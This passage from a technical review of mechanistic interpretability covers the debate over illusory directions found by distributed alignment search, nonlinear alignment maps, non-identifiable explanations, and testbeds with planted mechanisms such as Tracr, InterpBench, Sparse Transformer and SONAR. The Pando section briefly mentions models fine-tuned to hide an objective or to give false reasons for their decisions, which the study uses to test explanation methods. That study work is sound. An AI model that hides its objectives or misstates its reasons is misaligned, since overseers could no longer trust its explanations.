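Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave something to Mary." Earlier work had traced how the model predicts the final name. Attention heads move information between tokens. Those in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and those in later layers use this position to copy the other name. All of these heads read from and add to the residual stream, a running vector for each token.

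Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a block that processes each token separately, but the earlier work had found no significant role for it. A matrix reduces the MLP's 3,072 internal activations to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space are therefore disconnected from the MLP's output, and an illusory direction could use any of them.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction for the name's position inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. The aim was to make the model prefer the wrong name, and a value above 100% means that it did so on average.

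| What the swap replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Every direction in the residual stream is connected to some later part of the model, so "connected" there means readable by the three heads that do most of the copying.

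The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. If swapping one direction in a component has a large effect but swapping the whole component has none, the first swap has probably opened a route that the model doesn't normally use. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The test sentences had new names, objects and templates, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the MLP result. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

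Makelov and colleagues report a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, where swaps along learned directions made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". This may explain why ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one layer, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They show that ROME's edits are close to an intervention along a single direction. Such an edit can create a new pathway for producing the new fact in whichever layer it is applied.

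### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the swap in the MLP changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and interpret this as a failure to find any structure. The preference measure can show a large effect even when the model's answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone.

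Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently shifts the preference by half matters. This is reasonable, but anyone who checked IIA in this case would not have been misled. The three-coordinate network is more worrying because IIA does not reveal the problem there.

Wu and colleagues object that, in the experiment on facts, each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Any direction that makes the model give the source's answer would pass, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-2 XL stores facts.

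They also argue that the check for disconnected parts can reject a correct explanation. In the three-coordinate network, both teams accept coordinate 3 as the right answer. The output depends on the vector only through the weights (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of coordinate 3 is its component along those weights, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shorter vector in the swap moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so coordinate 3 looks illusory.

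The calculation depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, which they say would make the discrepancy larger. In this example, rescaling removes the discrepancy, because the swap turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5. But the illusory direction has the same connected part after rescaling, so it passes too. Neither version of the check can identify coordinate 3 in a network with a single output number. The check is more informative in GPT-2, because the MLP's matrix keeps up to 768 dimensions instead of one.

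The small network may not have a single correct explanation. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating its coordinates would make the illusory direction play the role of coordinate 3. Wu and colleagues make a related point with the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real model the rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, so it could not save the claim that this particular MLP carries the name's position.

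The two teams mostly agree on the facts about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues also located the position in the residual stream after layer 8, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70%, compared with 4% in the MLP. A successful swap along some other direction still shows how to control the model, which may be all an engineer needs, but it doesn't show that the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes.

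### Maps that do the computing themselves

The swaps so far replace a component along straight directions. A more general swap first passes the vector through an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, which turns it into a new list of variables. Researchers swap some of these variables and then apply the inverse of φ:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_b), with the named variables taken from φ(h_s))

In DAS, φ is a rotation. If the encoder stores a property along a curve, a rotation may miss it, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on φ, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

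1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialized transformers almost surely meet the second condition if numbers have unlimited precision. Roughly, the theorem holds because each activation identifies its input and each output has some activation that produces it. A flexible enough map can therefore compute what the algorithm would output and return an activation that makes the network produce the same output.

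In the toy encoder with vectors (n, n, t), the reader takes the verb from coordinate 2. A false explanation might be that the encoder computes s = n × t and the reader then computes s × t to choose the verb. Since t × t is always 1, s × t equals n, so this explanation gives the right verb for every sentence.

Suppose φ maps a vector (a, b, c) to (a, b × c, c), and s is the middle number of the result. "The dogs" is (+1, +1, +1), so s = +1, and "The pumps" is (+1, +1, −1), so s = −1. Swapping s from "The pumps" into "The dogs" gives the variables (+1, −1, +1). The inverse map divides the middle number by the last one, which gives the vector (+1, −1, +1), and the reader writes "is". Both sentences were plural, but the false explanation predicts "is" because s × t is now −1. The same works for all 12 pairs, so the IIA is 100%, even though only φ does any multiplication and the encoder and reader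 do none.

A linear map can't do this. The two vectors differ only in the topic coordinate, and swapping along any direction or subspace can lower coordinate 2 from +1 to 0 at most. So restricting the map to rotations is enough to rule out this explanation.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

A map that exists might still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps built from small reversible neural networks. In one test, the task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, IIA for this algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network keeps the two results. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where they are kept. The most complex map reached an IIA of over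 80% even on an untrained network.

They also tested Pythia language models on the task with the two names. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps could also match it, though less well, to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

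The theorem doesn't cover these experiments, because an untrained model doesn't meet its fifth condition. It also doesn't guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data, and in practice the maps failed for some algorithms. On the task with the pairs, an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the answer from it stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps.

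Linear maps did better at tracking what the models had learned. With linear maps, IIA for the largest Pythia model rose over training along with the model's accuracy, and came close to 100% only at the end. This supports the usual defense of DAS, that an intervention test is informative as long as the map is simple. But the defense assumes that the network stores the property linearly, and a test that builds in this assumption can't confirm it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they can learn a little of the task themselves.

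Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes. A large nonlinear probe could learn random tags, and they never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Testing on new data may be a better safeguard than a rule about complexity. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps on names absent from the training data, IIA was low. In the 2025 shared task, one team's nonlinear map beat DAS. Such a result is more convincing if the map also works on new words and fails on an untrained copy of the model.

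### Many explanations with perfect scores

More than one explanation can get a perfect score, even on a strict test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations.

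The paper's main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could instead check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. These are different algorithms with the same output.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they removed parts of the network, kept every circuit that still computed XOR perfectly on its own, and looked for logic gates that fit the activations of the remaining neurons. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values could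 represent the algorithms' intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation in the search from algorithms, and none did in the search from circuits.

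XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so these counts come from tests on very few distinct cases. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two explanations, and many of the 85 circuits probably overlap. However, they skipped the densest circuits in the larger experiments, so those totals are lower bounds. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, which suggests that a harder task constrains a network more.

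Nobody can run such a search on a language model. The largest network in the study distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. This doesn't prove that explanations of large models are equally ambiguous, but anyone who assumes they aren't needs to justify that assumption.

When several explanations pass the same tests, how much the choice between them matters depends on the purpose. If two explanations make the same predictions about every input and edit of interest, an engineer can use either. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. The choice matters when explanations agree on the tested cases but differ on others, or when a paper presents one of them as *the* algorithm. In Méloux and colleagues'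 experiments, preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out.

### Vectors the encoder never produces

The illusory swap in the two-coordinate encoder produced (0, −1), a vector that no sentence has. Producing such a vector does not by itself invalidate a test. The correct swap in the original toy encoder necessarily produced one too, because coordinates 1 and 2 are equal in every real sentence.

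The reader may respond differently to such vectors. Suppose it uses coordinate 1 to choose the verb, but outputs "is" whenever coordinates 1 and 2 disagree. Replacing coordinate 2 of "The dogs" with that of "The dog" then changes the verb to "is", as if the reader took the number from coordinate 2. If it did, the reverse swap, replacing coordinate 2 of "The dog" with that of "The dogs", would change the verb to "are", but the reader still outputs "is". A high score in only one direction is therefore a sign that the explanation may be wrong.

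Makelov and colleagues found traces of the illusory swap in GPT-2 when they measured the MLP's output along the direction that the name-copying heads respond to. Without the swap, this output hardly depended on the order of the names, but after the swap it depended strongly on the order, and in the opposite sense.

Lamsiyah and colleagues list other ways to leave the natural range, such as setting a feature very high, combining features that don't normally occur together, or editing several places at once. Besides replacement values from real texts, they suggest controls such as random edits of the same size and a range of edit strengths. An effect that appears only at strengths far above the feature's normal values is little evidence of the feature's normal role. They recommend choosing controls to suit the claim, because a failed control may undermine only part of it. For example, an edit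 that changes the intended property but also damages others still shows an effect on the intended one.

### Used parts that look unused

Interventions can also miss a part that the reader does use. Suppose the toy encoder's vectors are still (n, n, t), but the reader now falls back on coordinate 1 whenever coordinate 2 is 0. The verb still comes from coordinate 2 for every real sentence.

| Change to "The dogs" | Vector | Verb |
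|---|---|---|
| None | (+1, +1, +1) | are |
| Erase coordinate 2 | (+1, 0, +1) | are |
| Erase coordinate 1 | (0, +1, +1) | are |
| Swap in coordinate 2 of "The dog" | (+1, −1, +1) | is |

Erasing coordinate 2 alone has no effect, so a researcher might conclude that the reader ignores it. But erasing coordinate 1 alone has no effect either, so by the same reasoning neither coordinate would seem to determine the verb. Erasing both would remove the number, but would not show which coordinate the reader normally uses. The swap does show this, because it gives coordinate 2 a misleading value without triggering the fallback.

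Swaps can also miss information that the reader uses. If an encoder stores grammatical number in three places and the reader follows the majority, swapping any one copy leaves the verb unchanged, even though the reader uses all three. Changing the verb requires swapping at least two copies.

Language models do have such backups. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work in which switching off one component of a large language model activated later, normally inactive components. Researchers call this the hydra effect. GPT-2 also has backup attention heads that act somewhat like the ones that copy the name.

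Backup copies of information weaken any argument that a part must be unused if erasing it does no harm. For instance, erasing the subject noun's number after layer 8 of BERT doesn't hurt the choice of verb, but BERT could still be using the number there and switching to a copy at another token when the first is erased.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "overdetermination" for networks in which several pathways can each produce the same output on their own. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where too many explanations fit the same data. Limiting how complex an explanation may be helps with underspecification but not with overdetermination, because the network really does contain several such pathways. Researchers need more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

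### A proposal to state the assumptions

Every failure above violates an assumption that researchers seldom write down. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026), Lin and Liu proposed that papers on the inner workings of models should state these assumptions, as economists do when they make causal claims. Identification assumptions are the conditions that must hold for the measured effect to support the causal claim. For swaps, they list three: the tested part covers every pathway that matters, the swap doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the output score reflects the property in question.

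Their proposal has five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions fail.

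The fourth requirement matters most, because a paper could satisfy the third by copying a standard list. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections might become a formality. To meet the fourth requirement for the assumption about dormant pathways, researchers could run a check like the one for disconnected parts, or at least state what result would count against the assumption.

Lin and Liu graded ten well-known papers, including the study that traced how GPT-2 does the name task and the one by Makelov and colleagues. Eight abstracts only implied causal claims. The other two stated them explicitly but didn't name a strategy that would support them.

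| Does the paper … | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| have a section on identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| test what would prove its claim wrong? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| keep its scores separate from the assumptions behind the claim? | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The two papers with a "yes" in the last row are both critiques of existing methods.

The audit of ten papers can't show how common the problem is, because Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately rather than at random, and one person did all the grading. They say the audit isn't an estimate for the field. Missing assumptions don't make a paper's claims false, and the audit didn't check whether the assumptions held.

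In a follow-up, two graders assessed 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no section on assumptions in any of the 30, but the full papers may contain them. The graders also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements, either 19 or 26 papers offered a score in place of an assumption.

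## Encoders whose mechanism is known in advance

Even for a small XOR network, more than one explanation passed the intervention tests, and no one could tell which was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the network themselves. For example, we knew before making any swap that "the verb takes its number from coordinate 1" was false for the toy encoder, because we had written the reader's rule.

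For an ordinary encoder, an evaluator can only test an explanation's predictions, such as whether a swap produces the predicted verb. If the mechanism is known, the evaluator can also compare each part of the explanation with the mechanism and check whether the usual scores favor correct explanations over wrong ones.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to transformer parts. One kind of instruction changes each token's value separately, as an MLP does. Another selects some tokens and averages their values, as an attention head does.

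One program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first sets a variable called is_x to 1 for every "x" and 0 for every other token, then averages is_x over the current and earlier tokens. For the input "x a c x", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

The compiled network gives each token a vector of 14 numbers, and the compiler labels each number. Twelve of them hold the input. The first MLP writes is_x into one of the remaining two, and the attention layer after it writes the fraction into the other. The answer key therefore lists where each variable is stored, which layer computes it and which layer reads it. A method under test gets the weights and activations without the labels.

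This small network also has a counterpart to the toy encoder's coordinate 1. One of the twelve input coordinates is 1 whenever the token is "x", so after the first MLP it always equals is_x. A probe could detect "x" perfectly from either coordinate, but the attention layer averages only is_x. An evaluator with the key can therefore reject the input coordinate as the answer without running an intervention.

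The score depends on what counts as a match. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a network to recover programs from their compiled weights. The network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, but more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. Some of the programs that were equivalent but not identical may differ only in trivial wording. Others may compute the same result in a different way, which makes them wrong about the mechanism.

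Tracr's networks are unusually easy to read because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own coordinates. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a linear map that compresses the vectors into fewer dimensions. The counting network still worked with 6 numbers per token. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled version used a separate coordinate for each possible position. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the network exactly.

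### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks with ordinary-looking weights and a known circuit. They took the circuits of Tracr programs and trained new transformers to follow them:

1. Assign each step of the program to a component of the new network, such as an attention head, and leave some components unassigned.
2. Swap an assigned component's output between two inputs, and train the network to answer as the program does after the same swap.
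3. Swap an unassigned component's output, and train the network to keep its answer.
4. Train the network to give the right answer when nothing is swapped.

Earlier work left out the third step. Gupta and colleagues found that unassigned components in networks trained without it still affected the output, so the intended circuit was not the whole mechanism.

The collection has 86 small networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the task about Mary and John. The method being tested scores every connection in a network, and an answer key lists the connections that belong to the circuit. AUROC measures how well the scores separate those connections from the rest.

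On the 16 main networks, ACDC, which finds connections through interventions, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. Plain attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC.

Gupta and colleagues used swaps both to train the circuit into the network and to confirm it, so the answer key is open to doubt. When they set components to zero instead, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

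These testbeds are still in use. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a set of 121 RASP programs and the InterpBench networks. Newer testbeds are mostly designed to resemble language models more closely, since each InterpBench network performs only one small task.

### Grading a written description

FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, tests tools that describe parts of networks in words. The tool is given a function, queries it with inputs of its choice, and describes it based on the outputs. A description in words can't be matched against a list of connections, but the evaluator knows the function and can grade the description against it.

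This test is stricter than predicting which passages activate an SAE feature, where no one knows the true label. But the answer key describes only what the function does. The two ways of computing XOR compute the same function, so a description could be completely right without specifying which one a network uses.

Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, grade descriptions of a network by rebuilding the network from them. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, writes a transformer's weights in code, with no training. It then describes the network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session of the agent builds a new one from the description.

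All the rebuilt networks for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, were 100% accurate. This is weak evidence for the descriptions, because the agent had also solved these tasks without them. But with a description, the rebuilt network had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the original, compared with 2,043 times without one. On four language tasks, the rebuilt networks' predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals' when the agent had a description, and 0.51 when it didn't. These differences show that the descriptions contained information about the networks' design, but two networks of similar size that give similar answers may still work differently.

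Writing a language network by hand is also hard. The sentiment classifier built with this method relies on 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a crude rule for negation, and the network for recognizing paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer.

### A language model with readable parts

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead trained a language model on text in the usual way, but with an architecture that makes its parts easier to identify. The model has five layers and 256 numbers per token, and it learned from simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active for each token:

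MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each neuron has an input vector (a row of V_in) that determines when it is active, and an output vector (a column of V_out) that it adds to the token's vector. The MLP's output is therefore a weighted sum of 8 known vectors, the kind of decomposition an SAE is supposed to find.

These vectors are the answer key. Unlike Tracr's, this key has no labels, so the researchers had to check separately that the neurons make sense to people. In a detection test, descriptions of the neurons scored 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for descriptions of neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

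The measure of a match is mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true vector uᵢ, it takes the most similar learned vector rⱼ, and then averages over the N true vectors:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

An MMCS of 1 means the method found every true direction. Lower scores are harder to interpret. Suppose the true vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a method learns (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1). The first learned vector has a similarity of 0.71 to both true ones, so the MMCS is 0.71, even though that vector doesn't distinguish the two features and the second learned vector matches neither. If each learned vector can be matched only once, the score falls to 0.35.

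The measure also needs a baseline. With 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.24 on average, so a dictionary that has learned nothing would score about 0.24.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina compared an SAE with a transcoder on the third of the five layers. The SAE reconstructs the MLP's output from that same output. The transcoder has the same sparse design but predicts the output from the MLP's input. The table gives each method's normalized reconstruction error and its MMCS with the true output vectors.

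| Setting | SAE error | SAE MMCS | Transcoder error | Transcoder MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 active features | 0.068 | 0.38 | 0.024 | 0.66 |
| 8 active features | 0.036 | 0.46 | 0.009 | 0.71 |
| 16 active features | 0.025 | 0.47 | 0.007 | 0.72 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.053 | 0.37 | 0.036 | 0.56 |

The Matryoshka versions must also rebuild the vector from the early part of their dictionary alone, which pushes general features to the front.

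With 8 active features, the SAE's error of 0.036 would normally count as very good reconstruction, roughly an FVE of 0.96. Yet its MMCS was 0.46, less than a third of the way from the random baseline to a perfect score. Allowing 16 active features reduced the error by almost a third but hardly changed the MMCS. The transcoder with 4 active features had nearly the same error as the SAE with 16, but its MMCS was 0.66, compared with 0.47 for the SAE.

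The transcoder scored better on both measures in every setting, so reconstruction error ranked the two methods correctly. However, it did not show how far either method was from the true features.

The SAE could have learned the correct dictionary, because it had as many dictionary entries as the layer had neurons and, in the main setting, the same number active. But it had to work out which neurons had been active from their sum alone, and its simple encoder may not be able to do that accurately even with the correct dictionary. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina think the transcoder does better because imitating a computation makes it less likely to learn directions that are convenient but wrong.

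The transcoder's input directions can also be compared with the true input vectors, and their MMCS was only 0.56 in the main setting. (The SAE never receives the layer's input, so its encoder directions were compared with the true output vectors and scored 0.41.) A network can therefore reproduce a layer's output with an error below 1% while its input directions, on average, differ substantially from the true ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns more generally that a transcoder may predict the output through shortcuts and then fail on unfamiliar data. Part of the gap between the learned and true input directions may be harmless, because two input vectors can differ along a direction in which the layer's inputs hardly vary and still activate on the same tokens.

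This matters for explanations that researchers derive from transcoders. The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin came from a replacement model built with transcoders, so it primarily describes that replacement model. Šekrst and Geld note that the swap of "Texas" for "California" is still partly independent of the replacement model, because the researchers read the result from the original model's output.

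### Planting features in artificial vectors

It takes less work to leave out the model and generate the vectors directly. In the study that introduced partly random SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues also made vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They then trained four types of SAE with the right dictionary size and number of active features.

A feature counted as found if the cosine similarity was above 0.8. When every feature was equally common, the TopK type found 99.9% of the 3,200 features. The BatchTopK type, which fixes the number of active features only on average over many vectors, found 3, although its FVE was still about 0.67. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four types reached an FVE of about 0.71. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

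*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features in vectors of 768 numbers and imitates some of the structure of real concepts. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is, just as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The benchmark matches each learned vector to at most one true feature, which avoids the double counting in MMCS.

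In these tests, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next. They exploited the overlap between directions to reconstruct vectors more accurately without learning the true features, so choosing between the two methods by reconstruction accuracy would have favored the wrong one.

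*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses the same planted features to test the scores themselves. A good score should be higher for SAEs that have found more of the true features. One popular score, spurious correlation removal, starts from a deliberately biased probe, for instance one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the SAE features linked to gender are removed. When many features were removed, SAEs that had recovered the true features less well scored higher.

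Chanin could not check label scores or RAVEL in this way, because artificial features have no text to describe and no attributes to change, such as a city's continent. This testbed therefore can't validate the scores closest to claims about meaning and use.

### From planted mechanisms to ordinary encoders

The usual argument for these testbeds is that they are easier than the real problem. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task won't give faithful results in a large language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue similarly that SAEs are unlikely to work on real models if they fail on vectors that satisfy all their assumptions. Passing is much less informative than failing, and Lindner and colleagues treat it as a minimum requirement.

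However, a planted mechanism can be harder for some methods to find. Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might rely on something that real models have and compiled ones lack. This may have happened in InterpBench, where Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because of the training to perfect swap scores. They suggest this as one reason some gradient-based methods did badly. On MIB's ordinary language models, a form of attribution patching, which also uses gradients, came first. A failure on a testbed is therefore informative only if its cause would also be present in ordinary encoders. The SAEs' failure on rare features probably meets this condition, since real features also differ greatly in how common they are.

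Methods that did well on one testbed have already done worse on another. TopK SAEs found nearly all of the features when these were equally common, but fewer than half when the frequencies varied. Matryoshka SAEs came first in *SynthSAEBench*, but in the Sparse Transformer they recovered the true vectors less well than ordinary SAEs. The two studies measured recovery differently, but the hierarchy planted in *SynthSAEBench* may also suit a method that learns general features first. If so, which result is relevant to real encoders depends on whether they have such a hierarchy.

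There is some evidence that the testbeds resemble real models. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces several findings from language models, including that Matryoshka reconstructs poorly but does well on other tests. Gupta and colleagues used ACDC to remove components from compiled, InterpBench and ordinarily trained networks for the same tasks. The ordinary networks' accuracy changed more like that of the InterpBench networks than that of the compiled ones. This supports using InterpBench networks to compare circuit-finding methods on small tasks, but it provides little evidence about large encoders.

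Architectures designed to be readable make good testbeds, but the same design makes them unlike ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines models trained so that most of their weights are zero. An automated procedure could explain up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that matter most for prediction, but only 0–3% in ordinary models.

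One way to narrow this gap is to connect the two kinds of model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations. The training requires that a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina instead started from one of their sparse layers and trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. Each neuron in the MLP mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, and one responded to four unrelated patterns. Researchers therefore have an ordinary-looking layer whose ingredients they know, though it only approximates the original, with an error of 0.078.

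Another way is to plant a rule in an existing model, as researchers also do when they train a model to hide a word or an objective. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. They trained it to follow a hidden decision tree that used one to four of those facts. The method under test ran on ten example decisions, and a language model used the examples and the method's output to guess the rule. The researchers scored how well this guess predicted the fine-tuned model's other decisions and whether it named the right facts.

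When the models had not been trained to explain their decisions, or had been trained to give false reasons, gradient-based methods raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores tracked the facts that drove the decision, while the other methods' results mostly reflected which facts and values were in the input, whether or not the model used them.

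The test may be somewhat unfair to SAEs, because it used ready-made SAEs for Gemma, which might have no feature for a rule added later. It also provides less complete ground truth than Tracr does. Zhong and colleagues know which rule the model follows, but they don't claim the model stores it as a decision tree, so they can grade an explanation of what the decision depends on but not of how the layers compute it.

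## Tests on sentence encoders that turn a text into one vector

Ordinary sentence encoders have no known correct explanation to check against, but they are convenient to test because any component that uses their output gets all its information about the text from one vector. A sentence encoder can store several copies of a property, but all of them must be in that vector, whereas a language model may hold a backup copy in another token's vector. If the encoder has a decoder, researchers can edit the vector and see the effect in the decoded text.

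### SONAR and its decoder

*SONAR* describes a sentence encoder for 200 languages. The encoder's 24 layers produce a vector for each token, and the average of these vectors, a list of 1,024 numbers, represents the whole text. A 24-layer decoder then generates a text one token at a time, using only this vector, the chosen output language and the tokens it has already generated. If two vectors lead to different English texts, the difference between the vectors must be the cause, as long as the decoder doesn't pick tokens at random.

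The decoded text is usually close to the original but not identical. In one example, a long sentence about diabetes research kept all its names, but "cautioned" became "warned" and "early days" became "early stages". Some errors are worse. When *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* tried SONAR on a paragraph explaining that one can embed a text in French and decode it in English, the decoded version swapped the roles of the two languages. Someone who had edited the vector before decoding it might have wrongly attributed this error to the edit.

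The decoder can also supply information that the vector lacks, as *SONAR* points out, because it has learned which texts are likely. For example, it might write "Halifax" after "Dalhousie University in" without any help from the vector. Further training of the decoder, with the vectors unchanged, raised the average BLEU score for reproducing texts from 32.4 to 41.7, so the first decoder was responsible for part of the shortfall. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

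Vectors that work well for a decoder may work less well for measuring similarity. A version of the encoder trained only to translate scored 28.6 BLEU on reproducing texts. Adding plain reproduction to the training raised this score to 94.6, but it also raised the error rate on a hard test of matching sentences with their translations from 19.6% to 65.7%.

Many sentence encoders have no decoder, but researchers can train one afterwards. According to the *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, Vec2Text exactly recovers 60% of 32-token texts from the vectors of an OpenAI encoder. It guesses a text, encodes the guess, and uses the difference between that vector and the original one to improve the guess. Such a decoder is in effect a very large probe, which shows that the vector contains the information. The search engine that normally uses the vector may depend on very little of that information.

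### Labels and probes for sentence vectors

Some studies of sentence vectors use only labels or probes. In *SONAR SAEs*, Pochinkov and Darmawan trained a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on SONAR's vectors, with about 64 active for each sentence. They had a language model label features from the ten sentences that most activated each one. The same model then read a label and 12 other sentences in random order, and decided which sentences fit the label. Four of the 12 strongly activated the feature, and the other eight were random.

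One feature, labeled as responding to sentences that mention a cat, got a perfect score of 1. The score is F1, which combines precision P, the share of chosen sentences that were correct, with recall R, the share of correct sentences that the model chose:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

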